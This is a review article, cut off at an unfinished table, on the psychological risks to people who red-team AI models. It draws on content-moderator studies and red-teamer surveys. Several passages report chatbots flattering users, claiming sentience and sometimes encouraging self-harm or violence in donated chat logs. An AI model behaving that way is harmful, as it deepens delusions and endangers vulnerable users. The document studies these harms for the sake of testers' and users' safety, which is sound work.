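# Protecting human testers when AI models are red-teamed for psychological harm

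## Psychological harm from AI models and the people who test for it

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model behave badly, to find its faults before they hurt users. Much of it tests for output that would be dangerous no matter who received it, such as instructions for building a weapon. Some of it tests for conversation that psychologically harms the person taking part, for example by feeding a delusion, fostering dependence or unsettling their sense of who they are. Testing for psychological harm can put testers at risk, because someone may have to take part in a conversation to find out whether it is harmful.

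*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. The team was called red because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security teams borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from them. AI red-teamers mostly write prompts, read the replies, try other angles and document any harmful ones. They include salaried staff, outside experts, crowdworkers and volunteers. The AI company Anthropic once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers, who provoked the bad replies and judged how harmful they were. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models, and the organizers lowered the technical barriers enough for children to take part.

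Red teaming began in the military, and the approach it inherited fits psychological harm rather badly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. It concludes that their idea of risk tends to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Testers who have an attacker in mind count one forbidden reply as a successful attack. But a user who is lonely or has stopped sleeping isn't attacking the model, and the harm often doesn't come from any single reply that would have been forbidden.

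### What a model writes and what happens to the person

A transcript shows what a model wrote, but seldom whether the conversation harmed the person talking to it. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built automatic detectors for eight kinds of model behaviour, including claims of consciousness, promises of unconditional agreement and suggestions that the model is better company than people are. They deliberately call these behaviours risk factors rather than harm. An affectionate line that is benign once may be harmful when repeated every evening to someone with nobody else to talk to, and a detector that processes only the model's replies cannot identify the reader's circumstances.

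An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that counting a model's manipulative cues can be a poor way to predict its effect on people. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the model Gemini 3 Pro, while others read static information cards. For one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they gave it a hidden goal and left the tactics open. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use specific tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did and made them more willing to sign a petition, but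 the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in these effects.

Akbulut and her co-authors distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs when the person changes a belief or an action to their own detriment. Red-teamers can look for process harm by reading a model's replies, but evidence of outcome harm has to come from people, preferably with measurements before and after and a comparison group. The DeepMind team deliberately kept the stakes small, using invented investment funds and bonuses of a few dollars, because they did not think it defensible to cause participants real harm. Their results are therefore evidence about changed opinions and do not measure psychological injury.

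Companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship or romance, show a similar gap. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations from 110 adult users of two such services, Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. Emotional overreliance here means reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that erodes the user's autonomy. The lower figure covers only harm visible in the text, so it would exclude a user whose marriage was failing but who never mentioned it to the chatbot.

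Researchers have much more practice judging AI systems than studying their effects. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), an analysis of measures used in AI ethics, 57.3% of the measures assess the model, 42.6% assess its output, and 25.4% assess the interaction between user and output (some measures fall into more than one category). *Speaking to No One* (2026) describes the disturbances linked to prolonged chatbot use as neither uniform nor present in all users, so a few unharmed testers are weak evidence that a model is safe.

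### Identity destabilization and its neighbours

Mohit Chandra and colleagues developed a taxonomy of the possible effects from a survey of 283 people. It classifies the AI's behaviour, the negative psychological impact and the user's context separately, because they hold that harm arises from the interaction of all three. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, count 21 negative impacts in the taxonomy, including over-reliance, social withdrawal and existential crises. Harm to identity and self-perception has a separate heading from negative emotions and effects on mental health. The separate heading is a reason to take such harm seriously as something users report, but it does not show clinicians how to recognize it.

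A working definition of identity destabilization is a lasting loss of stability in a person's sense of who they are, what they value or which beliefs are their own. The term has no settled clinical definition, and clinicians cannot diagnose it. The nearest entry in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual is probably the identity disturbance listed among the dissociative disorders, which follows prolonged and intense coercive persuasion, such as that used by captors or cults. The fit is loose because a flattering chatbot does not coerce its users. Usage in AI research is even looser. For example, a table of real cases in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) combines "delusional thinking/identity confusion" in one entry.

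They are worth keeping apart, from each other and from several milder or merely different states.

- **Passing distress** fades by itself. A tester reads a cruel reply, feels shaken all afternoon and is fine the next morning.
- **Delusion** is a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift. A man is certain that he has worked out faster-than-light travel, and no failed calculation moves him, but his idea of who he is may be perfectly steady.
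- **Dissociation** is a feeling of detachment from one's own thoughts, body or surroundings. Four hours into a session, a tester has the sense of watching her own hands type. She still knows what she values.
- **Emotional dependence** concerns need. A user cannot get to sleep without talking the day over with a companion chatbot, and panics when the service is down.
- **Ordinary change of mind** goes through reasons. A woman argues with a model about rent control, checks the figures and switches sides; better figures would switch her back.

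In a case of identity destabilization, a chatbot might tell a user for weeks that her cautious side is a mask, until she can no longer tell which of her convictions she held before, and still cannot months later. These states overlap in practice. Someone who comes to believe he is a prophet has a delusion and probably a disturbed identity as well.

*Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophical account of how people use chatbots to tell stories about themselves, describes a possible mechanism for psychological harm. Friends and family push back when such a story departs from the facts. A chatbot designed for smooth engagement may challenge it too little, so the story can continue unchecked. The paper's example is a man named Chail, whose Replika companion confirmed his account of himself and reassured him of his abilities. This is an argument from a case, and testing it would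 require observing many people over a long period.

A weakness of the working definition is that it depends on stability, so it excludes a person whom a model manipulated into a firm new set of values, even if the family is alarmed. Dropping the stability criterion would be worse, because religious conversion and successful therapy would then count as injuries. The distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion handles the manipulated person's case better than any notion of identity does. The word "lasting" also makes the definition hard to apply, because an evaluator needs to know what the person was like before the conversation and has to check again long after it.

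### What donated chat logs show

Moore and colleagues studied how severe cases unfold, using chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The users or their families donated the logs, and many of the users came from a support group for people in their situation. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, then had another language model apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time, which is accurate enough to show broad patterns but unreliable for any single message.

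The paper studies delusional spirals, its term for long exchanges in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's commitment to a false belief. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Four users felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt watched. Flattery and agreement appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to one statement in the paper, and in more than 80% according to another. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Affection seems to have encouraged more affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and conversations ran more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others.

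The most serious exchanges were few. Users sent 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and one user died by suicide while messaging. The chatbot discouraged the user or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of its replies to these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The paper also gives this last figure as 17%, which is probably a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

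The study offers at most suggestive evidence about identity destabilization. One participant tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet, but none of the 28 codes covers changes in the user's sense of self. Researchers would have to reread the logs to determine whether identity destabilization occurred.

The study covers 19 people who came forward because a chatbot had hurt them, so it cannot show how common such harm is or what caused it. It had no comparison group, which leaves open whether heavy flattery sets these conversations apart from the many that end harmlessly. A person who is already becoming unwell may also both talk longer and draw out stranger replies. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and they excluded logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 cases include delusion because of how they were selected. The study does show that such cases exist,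 and it documents the order of events in unusual detail.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases but has the same limits. It analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 55.1%. The reports came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied logs to Moore's team. Some cases may therefore appear in both studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Loss of insight, the inability to recognize that something is wrong, was 37.9 percentage points more common in second-hand reports than in first-hand ones. Relatives may have written in about worse cases, but a person who has lost insight also has trouble reporting it, so a tester who says "I'm fine" may still have lost insight.

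### The people a test can hurt

A *tester in role* plays a part, such as an abuser or a patient, while probing a model. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this interactional labour. Unlike content moderators, who look at material other people have made, red-teamers help to make it, for instance by learning the coded language of white supremacists and writing in it. The characteristic danger is moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes to be wrong. As evidence that mistreating software can distress people, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew to be unreal. The signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated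 only by text. The experiment showed a short stress reaction, not lasting injury, so the case for moral injury depends on what red-teamers themselves have reported.

Playing a part gives testers some protection, because the model's flattery or cruelty is directed at the character. But this protection can fail. One of the 19 users in the donated logs began by having the chatbot write fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. The part may also resemble the tester's own experience, as when someone with a history of depression plays a depressed patient.

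An *exposed tester* talks to the model as themselves, so that researchers can observe its effect on them. Nguyen and colleagues left 41 transcripts of pure role-play out of their analysis because lines spoken in character need not reflect the user's real state of mind. For the same reason, a tester playing a deluded character can establish that a model will flatter the character, but only someone who might come to believe the flattery can show its effect on a user. The exposed tester therefore faces the same risks as a user, including delusion, dependence and identity destabilization, and may legally count as a research subject. Morrin and colleagues found a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the reports that gave a figure, so an afternoon's session could easily miss the harm, and running a test long enough to detect it could easily harm the tester.

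A *reviewer* reads transcripts but takes no part in the conversation, and so cannot steer it or help the person in it. The main hazard is secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering, which is best known from content moderators. Automation has not replaced reviewers. In the study of donated logs, software flagged 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as violent, and two of the researchers read them all.

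When developers fail to find a model's psychological harms before release, the *ordinary user* is exposed to them without having agreed to be tested. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Morrin and colleagues collected reports of harm, and where the onset is dated, it falls mostly between April and September of that year. They point out that growing use could explain this cluster equally well. Either way, nobody had screened these users beforehand, and no supervisor was watching who could have ended the conversation.

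## Evidence of harm to content moderators

Content moderators look at posts that users or software have flagged and decide whether a platform should take them down. Among the large groups whose mental health psychologists have studied, they are the most similar to AI testers. Like many testers, they work at a screen, judging disturbing material against a written policy, and many of them work for contractors. *Content moderator coping strategies* cites an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide in 2014, and the number has very probably grown since. But according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve moderators' wellbeing, and there is little agreement on what such studies should measure.

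Most studies of content moderators look for secondary trauma. Its symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive thoughts or images, a body that stays on alert, and constant watchfulness for danger. Some researchers use the term vicarious trauma when the person's view of themselves and the world also changes. The American Psychiatric Association's manual lists repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma as a possible cause of PTSD, but exposure through pictures or film qualifies only if it is part of the person's work.

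*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report by psychiatrists in Barcelona, describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who had moderated content for five years, including images of sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had daily panic attacks, intrusive images from her work, insomnia, vivid nightmares and intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. The timing and content of her symptoms suggest that her job caused them, but a single case can't show how often moderation causes such symptoms.

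### How common the symptoms are

The survey with the best-defined sample is in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). It covered one international company that serves the entertainment industry, and 160 of the company's roughly 200 moderators responded. The survey measured psychological distress over the past week using the CORE-10, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. Moderate to severe distress was present in 24.4% of respondents, and 33.75% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

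Spence and DeMarco compare these figures with two from earlier research. Among students, 17.2% had moderate to severe distress, and the average score in a general population sample was 4.7, against 10.69 for the moderators. Neither group matches the moderators in age, country or kind of work, so the gap suggests a problem but does not show that the content caused it.

An earlier anonymous survey, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), produced worse figures. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to share the link with colleagues. Of the 213 who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10.

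| | Anonymous survey | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy range on the CORE-10 | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| At or above the cut-off associated with depression | 47.6% | 33.75% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |

Only 6.9% of the anonymous respondents were in the healthy range. The other 93.1% had at least some distress, though most of it was low or mild.

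The anonymous survey's response rate is unknown, and moderators whom the job had hurt may have been more likely to answer. The company survey largely avoids this problem because 80% of those invited responded. Its figures were lower, as would be expected if self-selection had inflated the earlier ones. But the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly based in Asia. They received the link from staff at their own employer, which may have made some of them guarded, even though this survey was also anonymous.

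### What a clinical interview changes

Questionnaires can overstate illness, and *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, shows by how much. The researchers gave questionnaires to 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Trained interviewers assessed a separate group of 45 workers around Seattle, of whom 19 were moderators and 26 did data labelling or technical support. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design, analysis or publication.

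Based on questionnaires, 25.9% of the international moderators and 26.3% of the American ones (five of 19) probably had PTSD. When the interviewers applied the full diagnostic criteria, only one of the 19 had it. The questionnaires still pick up real distress, but it would be wrong to report on this basis that a quarter of moderators have PTSD.

The comparison group makes the study more informative than the surveys, but the scoring rule probably accounts for much of its most striking result, the gap in PTSD severity. Interviewers gave the moderators an average severity of 5.61 on a scale from 0 to 80 and the other workers an average of 0.04, which is a very large difference statistically. However, they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which included all 19 moderators but just one of the 26 other workers. The remaining 25 seem to have been counted as zeros in the average.

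The evidence on depression doesn't have this flaw. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 other workers, and 11 moderators had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the others. The paper's reported ratio of about eight to one for current mood disorders is based on those three people. Lifetime depression may also have started before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed reliably on depression. The other workers were more likely than the moderators to drink at hazardous levels (38.5% against 10.5%).

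### Does more exposure do more harm?

In the company survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.49 points higher on distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who saw it less often. Secondary trauma followed the same pattern. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, meaning that harm rises with exposure. But the two less exposed groups were almost identical, which suggests a jump at daily exposure rather than a steady rise. General wellbeing did not vary with exposure.

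Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between moderators' symptoms and the number of hours a day they spent on distressing material. The two results are compatible, since nearly everyone in the Washington study already did this work regularly, typically for about four hours a day or less, perhaps because employers had capped it. A study of people who do this work for two to four hours a day can't show much about the effects of eight, or about the difference between daily exposure and hardly any.

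The anonymous survey also suggests that the workplace matters. Daily exposure was associated with more distress and secondary trauma, but neither association was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Supportive colleagues may reduce the effect of the content, or distress may lead people to withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about resting. Respondents were surveyed only once, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

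Gauthier and colleagues followed people for three months. Frequent negative thoughts about oneself at the start predicted both PTSD symptoms and depression later, as did avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking. Negative thoughts are already close to a symptom of depression, so they are more useful as a warning sign than as an explanation. Neither study assessed moderators before they took the job, so some of the differences may have existed beforehand.

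### Wellbeing services and resilience training

Employers usually respond with counselling and other wellbeing services. In the company survey, moderators who used these services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but their distress was not significantly lower. *Content moderator coping strategies* reports that in the anonymous survey, moderators who used the services were no better off on any measure, although those whose employer offered them were in better health than those whose employer offered none. The most likely explanation is that employers who offer these services also treat moderators better in other ways. Comparisons between users and non-users could also hide a real benefit, because people tend to seek counselling when they feel worse.

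Moderators who worried about confidentiality had worse scores in both surveys. About 31% of the company's moderators had at least some concern about it, and they had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. The distress may cause the worry, since someone who is already struggling has more reason to fear that the employer will find out. Either way, the moderators who most need counselling seem to trust its confidentiality least. Many moderators nevertheless valued the services: 60.6% felt heard or valued because of them, and 40% thought their mental health had improved.

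The longest study of a support programme ran for 18 months at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators in the company's resilience training, which uses paid time during shifts to teach skills such as calming the nervous system. Secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.10 to 21.16 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

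The study's design can't show that the programme protects people, although Savio and colleagues read the steady trauma scores as a sign that it does. There was no control group, because the researchers considered it unethical to withhold the training from anyone. Only 131 of the 311 moderators supplied data at the last measurement, and the researchers could not tell who had resigned, who had ignored the survey and who had joined too late. If the most distressed moderators left, the average would look stable whatever effect the training had. The first measurement came after an average of two months in the job, so any early harm would already be part of the baseline. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them. All six researchers work for the company, which employs the moderators and runs the programme. Comparing two kinds of training, as Savio and colleagues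 suggest, would avoid the ethical objection.

### Tools that change how the material looks

Some protections alter the images that moderators see. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets its moderators blur pictures or turn them grey. Savio and colleagues cite early trials in which such filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites newer independent research in which blurring and greyscale failed to reduce harm. Expectation may explain some of the disagreement, since moderators in one of the early trials worked with unfiltered images first and could have assumed that the filter would help. People may also imagine what a blur hides.

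McDonough and colleagues tested a mental version of the same idea, a technique from guides for journalists in which people imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. The researchers recruited 202 people online, had them judge 32 images, many of them graphic, and told about half of them to picture the glass, with reminders during the task. Afterwards the participants read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Imagining the glass made no detectable difference to these intrusions, to anxiety or to mood. Short online sessions can't rule out a benefit over months of real moderation, but they give employers no reason to rely on the technique.

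Well-meant additions can make stress worse. In another experiment that McDonough and colleagues describe, experienced moderators became more stressed when they saw pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during their breaks. The visual tools matter less for AI testers, who work mostly with text and need to be able to read a reply to judge it.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Moderators have also taken their employers to court. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with moderators who had developed PTSD on the job, so no court had to decide whether the work caused their illness. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish court's ruling in another case that a moderator's mental health condition was due to work. That ruling comes closer to establishing what an employer owes, although it concerned one person under Spanish law.

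In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued Meta and Samasource, the contractor that had employed them. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports of PTSD diagnoses for more than 140 of them. A doctor's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire score, but these moderators had joined a lawsuit over their injuries, so their number can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

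Spence and DeMarco point out that the risk of litigation gives companies a reason to keep studies of their employees' mental health private, and the company in their survey did not want its data shared. The published evidence may therefore leave out some of the worst workplaces or some of the best.

### How far the findings apply to AI testers

Gauthier and colleagues argue that red-teaming could produce the same combination of repeated exposure, organizational pressure and poor support. They did not study red-teamers, so this is an inference, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

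Of the findings about moderators, those on exposure apply best to testers. A tester who spends every working day on abusive or suicidal conversations resembles the moderators with daily exposure, who had the worst scores in the company survey. Reviewers who read transcripts from real users are the closest match, because their work is essentially moderation and the suffering in the transcripts is real. A tester who reads a cruel story made up by a model knows that nobody in it was hurt, which may soften the effect.

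Secrecy is probably another risk that testers share with moderators. Among the international moderators in the Washington study, those who had told fewer people about their job had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. The smaller American group showed no such link, and the international result may only mean that people who feel ashamed or unwell talk less. Testers of unreleased models are often not allowed to discuss their work outside the company. In the anonymous survey, talking to colleagues was associated with better health, while talking to people outside work made no measurable difference. A confidentiality agreement may therefore do little damage if it leaves testers free to talk to each other, but freelancers working alone at home have no colleagues to talk to.

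The evidence on contract work is limited. Outsourced moderators tend to have lower pay and weaker protection, which probably matters. In the Washington study, nearly four in five of the international moderators earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less and most of the American ones earned $90,000 or more, yet the two groups had almost the same rate of probable PTSD by questionnaire. The study included only 19 Americans, so this comparison is too weak to show that pay and contracts are irrelevant.

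Testing differs from moderation in two ways. Testers help to write the harmful material, which may cause moral injury. Surveys of moderators can't measure that injury, because moderators judge posts that strangers have made, often within 10 to 30 seconds. A chatbot's replies also depend on what the tester has just written and, if the system has memory, on earlier conversations, whereas the material moderators see is usually not aimed at them. A video of a beheading, for example, is the same for everyone who watches it.

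The moderator studies also used questionnaires designed for other kinds of harm, which cover sadness, anxiety, intrusive memories and sleep. The scale for secondary and vicarious trauma comes closest to measuring a change in outlook, with items such as whether most people can be trusted. None of the questionnaires tests for delusion, dependence on a chatbot or identity destabilization. A tester who had begun to believe a model's flattery might feel unusually well and could score in the healthy range on all of them.

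## Evidence of harm to red-teamers

Researchers have studied red-teamers far less than content moderators. The direct evidence comes from two interview studies, a survey that included nine red-teamers, a small early survey at Anthropic, one before-and-after study of 20 volunteers, and a few red-teamers' own accounts. These sources suggest that testers can suffer from seeing disturbing output, from having caused it, or from being its target.

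The hazard that testers share with moderators is seeing disturbing output. Philosopher Evan Selinger and AI governance lawyer Brenda Leong wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 about serving on red teams. They expect to keep "remembering that dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair" for far too long, in a passage that Pendse and colleagues quote. WBUR's *AI red teams see the internet's worst so we don't have to* (2024), a radio interview with the two, describes the work as potentially "grueling and traumatic".

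Automating the attacks doesn't remove this hazard. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a language model attacked several others, but the research team still read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. The paper warns that people who review automated red-teaming face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers, though this is a judgement from experience, not a measurement.

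Testers can also feel guilt or shame about causing the output, because they had to think of a way to get it. Gillespie and colleagues quote a motto that Selinger and Leong's article proposes for red teams: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

Red-teamers who test for offensive material about their own group are also its targets. A red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate, label or test content, wanted diverse teams but said that these testers repeatedly see such material, which "can have a long-term effect on you".

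A single conversation can cause all of these harms. A gay tester who gets a model to write a homophobic sermon has to read it, knows that he asked for it, and belongs to the group it condemns. But different harms probably need different protections. Shorter shifts reduce how much harmful material a tester sees but may do little for someone who is ashamed of having written a clever prompt. The red-teamer in *AURA* liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". But a prepared list would be little comfort if the model's replies insulted the tester's family or faith.

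### Interactional labour and moral injury

Pendse and colleagues focus mainly on how red-teamers are harmed by getting a model to produce bad output. They use the term "interactional labour" for a cycle in which a red-teamer plays a malicious user, imagines what harm such a user could do, records what the model wrote and starts again. They compare each stage to a profession with similar demands: actors for playing the part, therapists for thinking about harm, conflict photographers for documenting it, and content moderators for the repetition. They collected no new data from red-teamers, so their argument depends on how closely the work of these professions resembles red-teaming.

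Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in something harmful can injure people in ways that watching it does not. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of PTSD, along with higher rates of depression and anxiety. Pendse and colleagues explain such findings partly by moral injury and partly by the psychologist Higgins's theory that people feel guilt, shame or anxiety when they fall short of the person they think they ought to be.

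In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, people became stressed when they gave shocks to a learner they knew was unreal. Pendse and colleagues cite this to answer the objection that red-teamers hurt nobody, whereas veterans killed people and slaughterhouse workers kill animals. However, the stress was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which is the version closest to red-teaming.

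The experiment is a good comparison for a tester who torments a chatbot that writes as if it were in pain. It is a weaker comparison for someone who gets a model to write racist propaganda, because nobody in that conversation appears to suffer.

The evidence from actors is more about the sense of self. Some actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer in medical training began to notice similar symptoms in their daily lives. Others mistook a character's thoughts for their own, had nightmares about the character's traumas or re-enacted parts of the role during a psychosis. These are case descriptions, so they can't show how often this happens, and an actor who became psychotic may have become ill for other reasons. Acting also involves the voice and body, and usually weeks of rehearsal, while red-teamers mostly type. Gillespie and colleagues raise a similar possibility when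 they compare red-teamers with undercover police officers, who sometimes experience a "loss of self" after regularly breaking rules for a good cause. They suggest this as a topic for research and acknowledge that there is little empirical work on red-teamers' psychology.

The comparison with moderators is broadly sound, but Pendse and colleagues misquote the anonymous survey. The figure they give for moderate to severe distress is actually the share of moderators who had any distress at all. About a third had moderate to severe distress.

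### What red-teamers report

Pendse's team and Gillespie's team both rely heavily on *AURA* for evidence of what red-teamers experience, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored all three papers. The three papers' accounts of moral injury therefore amount to one small body of evidence.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Nine survey respondents did red-teaming, and only four of those did nothing else. Seven interviewees had experience of red-teaming, one of them exclusively.

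From interviews and written answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. They did not measure skill or self-regard, so the finding shows that this happens to some workers, but not how strong or common the link is. One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs", absorb how people there use language and take it back to the team. Two survey respondents had guilt and intrusive thoughts and kept going over their past decisions outside working hours, and a third described the job as scarring their brain for money. Zhang and colleagues quote these three respondents as content workers in general, so they may not have been red-teamers.

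The harm appears milder in the survey's ratings than in its quotations. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts, and the average was 2.56, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. Average sleep quality was between fair and good. Both averages cover all 67 respondents, most of whom were moderators, and a few respondents could have had frequent nightmares even though the average was low.

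Respondents who spent longer on harmful content without a break tended to sleep worse. Red-teamers worked on it for 15 hours a week, with a median of 1.5 hours at a stretch, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. In 2023 red-teaming was rarely a full-time job, and people who now do it all day may be worse off. One occasional red-teamer was satisfied with walks and Tetris as breaks, but thought they should probably be mandatory for anyone doing similar work for six and a half hours a day.

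Zhang and colleagues later presented a list of eleven problems to 14 content workers in workshops. Moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least, although they strongly agreed that producing or analysing harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms. The low agreement on moral injury is little evidence against Pendse's account of red-teamers, because only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

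Five of the nine red-teamers in the survey had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 48 of all 67 respondents. They may have needed it less or had less access to it. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to go, while another interviewee pointed out that the wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors, the outside contractors who do some of the work. Gillespie and colleagues make a related point about the public red-teaming event at DEF CON, where nobody used the on-call therapists and the organizers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. But people who are ashamed of what they wrote may be the least likely to show it to a therapist they have never met.

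How an employer organizes the work may also matter. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They report problems including the marginalization of vulnerable red-teamers, and attribute these problems largely to the organizations. They also cite earlier research in which teams treated AI ethics duties as low-status chores and frequently gave them to women or other underrepresented members. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so the study provides little evidence on whether red-teaming follows the same pattern. More than half of the interviewees had been red-teaming for less than a year, which is too short to show much about long-term effects.

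### Anthropic's survey of 2022

The earliest and most reassuring evidence comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports, based on surveys and informal feedback, that the 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's red team enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions.

The published scores, however, come from a different task, reviewing finished transcripts. Fifteen reviewers submitted 49 responses about how the work had made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid. The highest average was 1.73, for attentive. Most comments were warm, and one reviewer called the tasks "so fun".

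These people worked under good conditions. Anthropic paid the reviewers by the hour, let them skip a transcript after previewing it, and gave them a chat channel with each other and the researchers. The researchers also sent the survey through that channel, which may have encouraged favorable answers even though the responses were anonymous. Red-teamers chose their own topics and could stop whenever they liked. About 50 of them, who had chosen to keep going, carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, which leaves hardly any time for dependence or a delusional spiral to develop.

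Anthropic considered reviewing potentially riskier than provoking the model, and restricted it to workers whom the researchers knew better. Pendse and colleagues' account suggests that provoking the model is riskier, because reviewers don't cause the harmful output. The survey has scores for only one of the two jobs, so it can't show which is riskier. But it does show that a small group who were well treated and free to skip tasks could read a lot of hostile text from 2022 models without much distress.

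### Eliciting insults about one's own group

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports before-and-after measurements, which the other studies lack. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. The derogatory Korean word for such a university is *jibangdae*, and people who attended one can face prejudice in hiring, dating and marriage. Each volunteer spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. The researchers had screened out applicants with certain symptoms of trauma and watched for distress throughout, so the results describe relatively resilient people under supervision.

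The volunteers answered questionnaires just before and just after the task. On one, the Subjective Units of Distress Scale (SUDS), they rated their present distress from 0 to 100. Others covered emotions, individual self-esteem, collective self-esteem (how people regard their group and their place in it) and stigma consciousness (how far people expect others to judge them by a stereotype). Kim and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. A *d* of about 1 means most volunteers changed in the same direction, but it doesn't show by how many points.

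| Measure | Change after 45 minutes | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
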